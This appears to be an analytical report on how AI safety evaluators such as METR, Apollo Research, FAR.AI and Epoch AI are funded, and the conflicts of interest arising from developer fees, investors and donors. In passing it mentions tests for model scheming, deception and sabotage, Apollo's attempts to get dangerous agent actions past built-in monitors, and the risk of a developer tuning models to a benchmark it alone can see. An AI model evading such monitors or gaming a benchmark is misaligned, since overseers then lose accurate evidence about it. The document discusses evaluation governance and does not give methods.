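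Low pay can also create conflicts of interest by making it more tempting for evaluators to discuss jobs with developers, as one METR evaluator did with Anthropic. METR could try to keep more of its staff by paying them more, or could make them wait before joining a company they had assessed. However, a waiting period would make METR's jobs less attractive unless METR also raised pay.

### Could this work for every developer?

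METR's work in 2026 has been very uneven across companies. Its list of publications for the year up to early November includes six reports devoted to Anthropic's models or safety work and two to OpenAI's. Counting the assessment of Anthropic's research brings Anthropic's total to seven, and counting the Hugging Face investigation brings OpenAI's to three. No report on the list is devoted to any other single developer, although Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report.

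More donations might do little to change this, because developers decide whether to give METR access. METR's 2025 collection of companies' safety policies also included policies from Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. None of those four took part in the first Frontier Risk Report.

If all eight companies let outside evaluators in, money and staff would soon become a problem. Seven reports a year on each company would come to 56, more than five times the ten single-company reports counted above. The reports vary a lot in size, so the comparison is rough. But METR lists only about 25 technical staff on its website and couldn't take on nearly that much work without hiring many more people from a very small field.

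METR could reduce the load by regularly assessing a whole company instead of each model at its public release, an approach it considers much more promising for risks from misaligned AI. A company that releases six models in a year might then need one or two broad reviews instead of six rushed ones. METR planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report process in late 2026, and wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of how developers use AI internally. Biology, hacking and safeguards would still need separate testing. METR does little of that work, and the other evaluators would need their own donors.

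## Charging developers for evaluations

An evaluator without as much donor funding as METR can charge the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company buys outside evaluations, with excerpts from its contracts.

OpenAI first decides what kind of help it wants. For an independent evaluation, it chooses which risk to test, and the outside team chooses the methods. Outside teams tested GPT-5 this way for hacking, deception and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things.

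OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its own evaluations. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organizations outside the major developers could repeat that experiment, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI also recruits specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that doesn't refuse, and to score how useful the model's answers would be to a novice.

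In each case the developer chooses what to test. An evaluator that works only on commission will never test something that no developer asks about, even if it is free to choose its methods.

Apollo asks developers for fair market value, FAR.AI for market rates, and Epoch AI for at least what industry consultants charge, but none of their policies includes an actual rate. So few developers buy evaluations that there is hardly a market to take a price from, and consultants' rates are probably the best guide available. If the fee is too low, the evaluator's other supporters subsidize the developer. A fee far above the going rate would be partly a gift, and the evaluator would have more to lose by upsetting the client.

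A developer that pays for an evaluation may also own the results. OpenAI's sample terms allow for contracts in which the evaluator keeps the rights to its work, and for others in which OpenAI owns the rights and licenses them back to the evaluator for noncommercial research. In both cases, the evaluator needs OpenAI's approval to publish. The terms also make the contract confidential, so an evaluator that signed them probably couldn't reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent.

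### What developers say about payment

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with cash, free or discounted model use, or both. Some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

This offer seems broader than before. In mid-2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". The institute's survey had asked whether OpenAI commissioned tests from organizations with no financial ties to it. OpenAI said yes and mentioned the payments in the same answer, so it apparently doesn't regard a fee as a financial tie.

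OpenAI's promise rules out contingent fees but doesn't cover renewals.

Google DeepMind also pays outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), but it didn't name the ones who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's own experts then rated how serious the problems were and wrote the reports. Under this arrangement, a tester could be completely frank with Google without the public seeing what it wrote.

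Readers also can't find out how much an unnamed tester depends on Google, and the tester doesn't risk its public reputation by being lenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes outside tests of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro for deception and sabotage, again without naming the testers. Elon Musk's company xAI has also told the institute that it commissioned outside tests, but didn't say from whom.

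Anthropic has said less about payment. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), it answered the question about outside testing by referring to its system cards and transparency web page. It has apparently paid for outside work at least once, since Epoch AI lists a small 2024 benchmark pilot for Anthropic among its collaborations and consultations.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers of its risk reports must have reasons to be candid, which excludes any team that would "depend entirely" on continued work with AI developers for its income, reputation and success. The word "entirely" makes this rule easy to satisfy, because an evaluator that gets 95% of its income from developers would pass. But Anthropic is right to count similar companies as well as itself, since an evaluator may fear that they will all react to a harsh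 report in the same way.

Anthropic's policy is stricter about other conflicts. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in the company. The people involved also can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic doesn't say whether a fee would count as a financial interest. These rules apply to reviews of its risk reports, not to ordinary tests of a new model.

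### Apollo's rules

In November 2025 Apollo Research published some details of its internal conflict of interest policy. It accepts clients' money under four rules.

| Apollo's rule | What the rule prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No work if the pay depends on the outcome | A bonus for a favorable result | Apollo hopes for another contract |
| No other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | A reward outside the contract | One developer's contracts supply most of Apollo's income |
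| Anyone with a financial interest in an organization stays out of its evaluation | Staff protecting the value of their own shares | Someone with shares in a rival takes part |
| No work that would misrepresent its research or results | Apollo knowingly lending its name to a misleading account | An unfavorable result never appears at all |

The ban on other grants and investments is well designed. It also covers organizations that Apollo expects to evaluate, so a developer can't invest in Apollo shortly before becoming a client. Apollo can still raise money from investors who aren't clients.

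Apollo's recusal rule is broader than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which bars only lead auditors from holding shares. Apollo doesn't say whether the rule also covers someone who is discussing a job with the developer, though a future salary is a financial interest in the everyday sense.

The ban on misrepresentation is harder to apply, because Apollo has to decide whether to accept a job before it knows the results. The ban would be most useful during negotiations, when Apollo could cite it to refuse a client who wanted the right to publish only the reassuring parts of a report.

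The largest gap in Apollo's published rules concerns repeat business. The rules don't limit the share of Apollo's revenue that can come from one developer or from all developers together, and they don't require Apollo to disclose either figure. Apollo may have internal limits that it hasn't published.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Apollo found no evidence that the version of GPT-5.5 it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it used for comparison. OpenAI probably paid for the test, since it offers to pay every evaluator and Apollo usually asks to be paid. The finding may well be correct, but a reader would want to know how much of Apollo's income came from OpenAI that year. The finding would be easier to trust if the share were 5% than if it were 50%.

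Apollo also starts each new project at its strictest level of privacy, and staff must justify relaxing it. This is a sensible precaution for research that could help someone misuse AI, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Apollo kept a result private because it was dangerous or because it would have embarrassed a client.

### FAR.AI's cap

FAR.AI has dealt with the problem of repeat business more directly. Its consulting policy, in *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its yearly revenue. The cap applies to all developers combined and includes money from charities acting on their behalf, so it is much stricter than the 10% limit in British auditing, which applies to each client separately.

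If every developer stopped paying FAR.AI at once, it would lose no more than a tenth of its income. That would hurt, but it shouldn't threaten its survival, so FAR.AI can risk giving a client bad news.

The cap also limits how much FAR.AI can earn by charging developers. If it raised $9 million from donors and other sources, it could accept at most $1 million from developers, which would be 10% of the $10 million total. Under a cap like this, developers' fees can add at most about 11% to an evaluator's other income.

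FAR.AI seems to charge out of fairness more than a wish to grow. It asks companies for market rates "where practical", to avoid subsidizing them, and may work for free for governments, standards bodies and nonprofits whose aims it shares. Donations still fund most of its work.

FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers. The policy page doesn't include the figure, though it links to FAR.AI's tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Publishing the fraction every year would let readers check whether FAR.AI stays under the cap without revealing what any one client paid, so it might not breach confidentiality terms like OpenAI's.

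The policy still has gaps. The cap applies to revenue, and the policy doesn't mention free model use, which could be worth a lot to an organization that runs many tests. It also has no recusal rule like Apollo's for staff who own shares. FAR.AI also recommends improvements to its clients, while Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate. The cap makes this less worrying, because income from advice and testing together can't exceed 10% of revenue.

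A more serious problem is that the public may never hear what FAR.AI finds, even if it tells the client the truth. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish what it learns as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. Yet it admits that NDAs often prevent it from commenting on paid work, including its results from testing unreleased models.

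FAR.AI can reproduce some of these findings later. It refuses any agreement that would jeopardize its freedom to comment on publicly available models, so it could repeat a test after the model's release and publish the new result. This wouldn't work for tests that need a version without safeguards, which the public can't get. Retesting would also miss any serious flaw that the developer fixed before release. FAR.AI would also have to find someone else to pay for the second test.

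### The FrontierMath dispute

In late 2024, a contract between OpenAI and Epoch kept the existence of a payment from OpenAI secret for a time. Epoch was building FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems for comparing AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI provided money and technical expertise.

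More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Epoch had them sign NDAs and told them not to discuss the problems by email, so the answers wouldn't leak to AI companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, based on a contractor's account, that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. The contractor then complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians had not been told about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized (Fortune, 2025).

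Epoch's account of the contract includes these terms:

- OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could see all of them, and the solutions to all but 50.
- Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

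OpenAI had bought access that its competitors lacked, but not the right to block a bad score. It could also decide when the public learned of its role. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose that role before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

The 50 problems with secret solutions were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's models independently. But Epoch was still preparing the set when the dispute began, so it could not yet have confirmed the o3 score. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

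Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted this in writing. Others argued that such an agreement would not address most of the risk, because OpenAI could still test many experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. Its models might then do better on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems elsewhere. This seems right, so OpenAI's exclusive access is a problem even if everyone kept their word.

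Epoch was partly responsible for the secrecy. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from. Epoch later said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. Besiroglu said Epoch should have refused any deal that didn't let it be open with the mathematicians.

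Epoch's explanation doesn't give the price. One commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned only 300. The commenter's cheapest scenario comes to about $190,000 for 300 problems, excluding overheads.

None of this shows that OpenAI's money changed a result. The o3 score came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch could have published a lower one. Still, Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for its models. The contract also hurt OpenAI, because its good score would have been more convincing on a benchmark it couldn't see.

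Apollo's four rules probably wouldn't have prevented the dispute. OpenAI paid under a contract for specific work, and there is no sign that the price depended on how o3 performed. FAR.AI's promise to say when paid work has informed its research would have helped more, because it would have required disclosure in November.

### What Epoch has changed

By June 2025 Epoch had committed to keeping ownership of the benchmarks it develops in future. It will also offer AI companies equal access, either by publishing a benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee. It plans to tell all contributors who is paying, and not to release a benchmark without naming its funders.

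These commitments came too late for FrontierMath. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of problems, and would again be the only AI company with access. In March 2025 the foundation Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, even though OpenAI owned the benchmark's core problems.

Epoch is now much more open about its clients. Its list of collaborations includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. It also commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Before accepting a client, it asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

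Epoch AI lists the size of nearly all its large donations but gives no amounts for its company contracts. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, so companies must supply less than half. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's share is closer to 2% or 20%. Epoch could fix this by publishing the percentage of its funding that comes from each developer, or from all of them combined if its contracts forbid more detail.

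### When does charging make sense?

Fees have advantages over donations. They make developers pay for work that benefits them, and an evaluator can use any profit to fund research for the public, as Epoch does. Fee income also grows with the amount of testing, since each new model could bring in the money for its own evaluation. An evaluator that relies on donations has to persuade donors to give more whenever developers release more models.

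Another advantage of charging is that readers can measure a fee. An evaluator can disclose what share of its revenue came from a developer and cap that share. METR refuses developers' cash but still depends on their goodwill, which readers can't measure. A small, disclosed fee might worry a well-informed reader less than an evaluator's unstated hope of being invited back, although evaluators that charge usually have that hope too.

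The more an evaluator grows on developers' fees, the less independent it becomes. Under FAR.AI's cap, fees can expand an evaluator's budget by at most about 11%. Without a cap, fees can pay for a much larger organization, but developers can then shrink it by taking their business elsewhere. An evaluator that has used two large contracts to double its staff will find it very hard to publish something that might lose it both contracts.

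An evaluator could look for customers other than AI developers. Epoch has worked for the EU AI Office, a British government department, an electricity research institute and investment firms. This brings in money that no AI developer controls, but most of it pays for data, forecasts and advice. An investment firm has less reason than a developer to pay for a test of whether a model schemes against its developer. Investors may also own shares in AI companies, which would give them a reason to prefer good news.

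Paid work also takes up the time of scarce specialists, and when it is confidential, it leaves them less time for work the public will see. The public still benefits if the developer fixes the problems they find. But when Epoch was considering whether to test unreleased models for developers, it worried that NDAs would stop it from sharing what it learned, which would defeat its purpose of informing the public.

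Evaluators may compete for contracts, and a developer in a hurry could prefer a quick, cheap test to a thorough one. Apollo Research commits to actions that would help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, but a firm can keep that commitment and still lose business to a less careful rival.

Charging developers suits some evaluations better than others. A fee does relatively little harm to a test of safeguards, since users would soon expose an evaluator that was too lenient. Charging is much riskier when an evaluator judges a company's overall safety from confidential evidence. An evaluator that does both could charge for safeguard tests and fund safety reviews with donations, but a developer angry about a safety review could still cancel its contract for safeguard testing.

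## Evaluators with investors and products to sell

Investors can give a new evaluator far more money than its first few contracts would bring in. In return, they own part of the company, and they make a profit only if it pays dividends, lists on a stock market or finds a buyer. A startup that only covers its costs each year therefore disappoints its investors, even though the same result would be fine for a nonprofit.

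Investors pay for a startup's future growth, so losing a client can reduce its value by much more than the lost fee. In January 2026 investors valued the company behind LMArena, a popular public ranking of AI models, at $1.7 billion. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts this at about 57 times the company's 2025 revenue. At that multiple, losing a $1 million contract could take $57 million off a company's value on paper. This estimate is crude, since investors might worry more about a damaged reputation than about one client. But founders and employees of startups usually own shares, so a report that drives away a client could make them poorer.

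### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research started out under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a young project. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* lists one grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. In December 2024, Apollo was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft (Apollo Research, 2024). But it was still looking for recurring seven-figure donations, and its leaders spent much of their time on fundraising.

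On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a PBC. It gave three reasons:

- Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale.
- Safety research and tools were so far behind that catching up would take a much larger organization.
- AI safety was going to be a large market, which Apollo wanted to help create.

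Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explained the thinking in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He expected an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capitalists would supply that money faster than donors. He also argued that the most influential players in almost every field have been companies and governments, rarely nonprofits. If safety becomes a big business, he wants the leading firms to care about extreme risks.

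The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round (a startup's first large sale of shares). Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but did not disclose how much it raised. No AI developer appears on its list of investors, which fits its rule against taking investments from organizations it evaluates. The money was for a new product team, separate from the researchers. Donors still pay for some of Apollo's governance work and research.

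The new company also needed the intellectual property that Apollo had built up as a nonprofit, partly with donors' money. If the company had taken the property for free, gifts meant to serve the public would have enriched shareholders. So Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit is supposed to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, such as the science of scheming, though Apollo had not settled the details as of January.

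Paying an independently assessed price was the right approach. But Apollo chose the valuer and named neither the firm nor the price, so donors who read the announcement couldn't judge whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. Apollo had at least said publicly in 2023 that it might convert, so donors had some warning.

### What the mission seats can stop

Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. The directors of any public benefit corporation may weigh its public purpose against profit, but these two have a mandate to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

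The third and sixth board seats are reserved for mission directors. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so Kokotajlo had one vote in three. If the board grew to five seats, his share would fall to one in five. A sixth seat would add a second mission director, and the two together would hold a third of the votes.

Under ordinary majority voting, the mission directors can't block a proposal without votes from other directors. Kokotajlo needs one other vote on a board of three or four, and two on a board of five. On a board of six, the two mission directors together need one other vote to force a tie. In its announcement, Apollo doesn't mention a veto or explain who appoints and removes the mission directors, but it says it is working on further safeguards.

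A director in the minority can still ask awkward questions, see plans early and resign in public. It would embarrass Apollo if its first mission director left because he thought it had been too lenient with a client. An independent director can also help guard against motivated reasoning, which Hobbhahn says he personally worries about. He writes that for almost every choice of profit over safety, someone can argue that the profit will help safety in the long run. A director who won't share in the profit should find it easier to spot bad arguments of this kind.

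The board seats offer much less protection for individual findings. A board might vote on selling the company or closing its evaluation team, but it is unlikely to hear that a researcher dropped an awkward test or chose a milder word in a report to OpenAI.

PBC status may not restrain investors much either. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, said that no investor had seemed to care that Fulcrum was a PBC, and believed the same was true of Theorem, a second startup. This suggests that investors don't expect the public purpose to cost them much.

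### Testing a company and selling to it

Apollo Research's product, Watcher, checks what an AI coding agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions, such as leaking a password or deleting a project. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a free version and an enterprise version. According to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month for multinationals and for fast-growing companies that build agents.

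The developers whose models Apollo tests could also be its customers. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes tools for "developers and deployers of AI agents", and Hobbhahn's essay lists better tools for AI companies' own safety teams as a product worth building. OpenAI could therefore be deciding whether to buy Apollo's software while Apollo is deciding how to word a report about OpenAI. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while selling it consulting. Apollo's published conflict of interest rules don't mention software sales.

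Watcher can also give Apollo a reason to be too harsh. It competes with the monitors that developers build into their own coding agents. In 2026 Apollo tested two of these, Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code and OpenAI's auto-review in Codex, by trying to get dangerous actions past them. Watcher works with both agents, so if Apollo reports that the built-in monitors are weak, companies using the agents have a reason to install Watcher. The sales pitch in Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* includes the claim that existing guardrails aren't good enough.

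Apollo's conduct so far counts against this suspicion. It is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found, and it publishes monitoring research partly so that AI companies can improve their own systems, which makes Watcher less necessary. Still, these tests would be easier to trust if they came from an organization that doesn't sell a monitor.

The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out. Apollo could go easy on one developer's model to protect a contract and still exaggerate the dangers of coding agents in general to sell Watcher.

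Apollo depends on developers in other ways. Watcher connects to Claude Code and Codex through "hooks", places where these programs let outside software intervene. Anthropic and OpenAI could change the hooks, or improve their own monitors until few people wanted Watcher. Apollo's home page also includes praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. This praise probably helps sell security software to cautious companies, and OpenAI's leaders might hesitate to give more after a damaging report from Apollo.

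A separate product team helps only if it is really separate. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the monitoring team has a research group and a product group that "feed into each other". This makes sense for building a good monitor, since researchers learn from failures in real use. But Apollo lists Hobbhahn under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product", so the person who runs the company, including its evaluations, is also closely involved with what it sells. To keep sales from influencing its reports, Apollo could give the final say over them to someone with no product responsibilities.

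Selling products can make an evaluator more independent, because it can bring in money that no developer controls. Suppose an evaluator gets $5 million a year from developers and $5 million from donors. If it starts selling $40 million of software a year to ordinary companies, the developers' share of its revenue falls from 50% to 10%. It could then lose every developer as a client and survive. The risk is that evaluations become a small sideline that investors see little reason to continue if it causes trouble.

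Apollo could remove its most obvious conflict of interest by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer whose models it evaluates. There are only a handful of these developers, so Apollo would probably lose little income. The loss of impact might be greater, since Hobbhahn thinks safety work still matters most inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. Apollo could instead disclose any such sale in the relevant evaluation report, which would be a weaker remedy but would cost it almost nothing.

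### Could Apollo have grown as a nonprofit?

METR has shown that donors can pay for a large evaluator, but it raised most or all of its $71 million in new commitments after Apollo had converted. Apollo had recently struggled to find recurring gifts of even a few million dollars when it was making its plans, so its doubts about donors were reasonable. A similar organization choosing its form today would have better reason to try donors first.

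Apollo's argument is also stronger for products than for evaluations. The seed money was for products, and developers were already buying evaluations from Apollo as a nonprofit. It could have set up a company to sell Watcher and kept the evaluators in the nonprofit, with their own management and budget. That split would have made it harder to share staff and data. Hobbhahn considers data one of the main benefits of a business, because he expects companies that sell safety tools to get real-world data that researchers would otherwise struggle to obtain.

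Hobbhahn's essay supports a split in some respects. He thinks most AI governance work belongs in nonprofits, or in small teams protected from the need to make a profit, and he calls monitoring the most obvious case for a product. His first example of a safety company "getting pulled sideways" is an evaluator that starts by selling safety tests to AI companies. The companies then ask for tests of what their models can do and for environments to train them in. This work pays better, so the evaluator gradually becomes a supplier to the companies it meant to check.

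There are few signs of this at Apollo. By May 2026 evaluations had become its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, which isn't an obvious way to make money. Apollo explained that nobody can tell from tests of today's models what the next generation will do. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. This is a large commitment for a small organization, and Apollo has promised two public reports.

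### When a developer might buy the evaluator

Selling the company is one of the main ways investors get their money back, and AI developers are among the richest potential buyers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be worth more if it didn't sell.

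Refusing so much money is good evidence that Goodfire's leaders don't simply want to please OpenAI. But the sum also shows how much an investor-backed evaluator might have at stake. A price of $5 billion would be 5,000 times a $1 million evaluation fee, so even a small chance of a future offer could matter more than next year's contract, and limits on fees don't address this.

Apollo bans investments from organizations it evaluates, but the ban gives little protection against a full takeover, because the new owner could rewrite the rules. The mission directors could object, but they would be in the minority.

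An evaluator could promise in its charter never to sell itself to a developer, or give its mission directors a veto over such a sale. Investors would probably pay less for its shares, because the promise would rule out some of the most likely buyers. They would also know from the start that pleasing developers couldn't lead to a buyout by one of them.

### Irregular and LMArena

Two other investor-backed testers have raised large sums. The table lists the investors in the companies' latest announced rounds and in Apollo's seed round.

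| Company | Investors | Who pays for its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 50Y (lead), Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas, Bryan Johnson | Developers, for evaluations; other companies, for Watcher |
| Irregular | Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures (leads), Swish Ventures, and individuals including Assaf Rappaport and Ofir Ehrlich | AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic |
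| LMArena | Felicis and UC Investments (leads), Andreessen Horowitz, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed, Laude Ventures | Customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft |

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, raised $30 million of its $80 million from Sequoia and about $50 million in a second round a few weeks later, according to CTech. A source cited in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) said the deal valued the company at $450 million. Irregular (2025) reported only "millions" in annual revenue at the time, so its investors were expecting it to grow a great deal.

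METR emphasizes its distance from developers, but Irregular advertises its closeness to them. It works "side by side" with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes its business as practical tools, not governance or theory. Sequoia Capital, its lead investor, sees this closeness as a commercial advantage. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* argues that working inside the leading AI companies lets Irregular see threats before others can, and develop defenses before the models come out. If a developer shut Irregular out after a harsh report, Irregular would lose an evaluation client and part of what makes its security products attractive.

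LMArena publishes a ranking of AI models based on which ones people prefer. Visitors to its website type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous, but it has become valuable to the companies whose models are on it, so LMArena faces some of the same conflicts of interest as a safety evaluator.

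Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded LMArena in 2023, and the university system's investment arm later helped lead its $150 million funding round (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2025, LMArena launched a paid service that tests models for developers and other businesses. The service was bringing in $30 million a year by December, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, and Sacra estimates that this had risen to $100 million by June 2026. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers, all of which have their own models to promote.

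LMArena's investors understand that it has to look neutral. In *Investing in LMArena*, a16z hopes that "Arena-tested" will become a trusted seal of approval, and lists staying neutral among the main challenges. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, the company's main safeguard is that the official ranking counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. This stops voters from favoring a brand they like and makes a high ranking harder to buy.

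Developers can still use the paid service to prepare for the ranking by testing unreleased versions of a model on the same platform, with prompts from the same public, and then releasing whichever version voters like best. In April 2025, before the paid service began, a group of LMArena's competitors alleged that its partnerships with selected developers had helped them game the ranking. LMArena strongly denied this. The competitors had a commercial reason to complain, but a customer that can test versions this way before release has an advantage even if LMArena counts every vote honestly.

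LMArena's customers compete with one another on a public leaderboard, so if it favored OpenAI, Google would have a strong reason to look for evidence and complain. Apollo and Irregular mostly lack this protection, because developers who buy confidential safety tests can't see one another's results.

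## Gifts and public money

Foundations and governments don't sell AI models, but gifts can still come from people with a financial interest in developers. Several of the largest donors to evaluators have also invested in AI companies, and more gifts may soon come from people who got rich at Anthropic. Governments can put their own pressures on evaluators, and they can lose interest in testing AI.

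### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants and advises other donors. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the money went to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health.

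Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donates money partly on the advice of outsiders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes how twelve outside advisers helped allocate an expected $34.92 million of his money. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, set up the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

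The Audacious Project, whose backers include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, arranged METR's first large sum of funding. METR doesn't say which backers provided that money.

The table lists some of these donors' gifts to evaluators and related groups. It draws on Epoch's donor list, Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records. The figure for FAR.AI also comes from Longterm Wiki.

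| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $47.8 million in nine grants | June 2022 to October 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36.6 million | November 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND, for its part of Canary | $10 million over three years | September 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Apollo Research | $3.7 million in two grants | The first in June 2023 |
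| Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | FAR.AI | $200,000, plus a $719,000 matching pledge | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Epoch AI | $646,000 in two grants | May and October 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly | Epoch AI | $600,000 | January 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Epoch AI | Not published | December 2025 |

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient, which supplied about 96% of the $50 million in large gifts for which Epoch publishes an amount. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but it doesn't name Coefficient. METR publishes few amounts, so readers can't work out how much it depends on its largest donor.

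### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Anthropic says that Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021 and that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn invested again in the second round. So the main people behind three of these funders have invested in a company whose models evaluators test. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Schmidt made his at Google, whose parent companies now develop AI themselves.

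In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes reports that Tuna wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple and their foundation own no part of OpenAI, though the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017.

Because of the transfer, the couple won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but their charities will have more to give. If a damaging report took 1% off the value of a $500 million stake, the loss would be $5 million, more than Coefficient's two grants to Apollo combined. That is still a tiny part of the roughly $20 billion that *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) attributes to the couple and their foundation. The stake may be worth much more now, since Anthropic's value has risen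 greatly.

Tallinn has publicly described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names the source of each grant, so readers can see when the money is his. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. So although he is a shareholder, he may not want evaluators to be gentle with AI companies. It's unclear whether Schmidt still holds his Anthropic shares.

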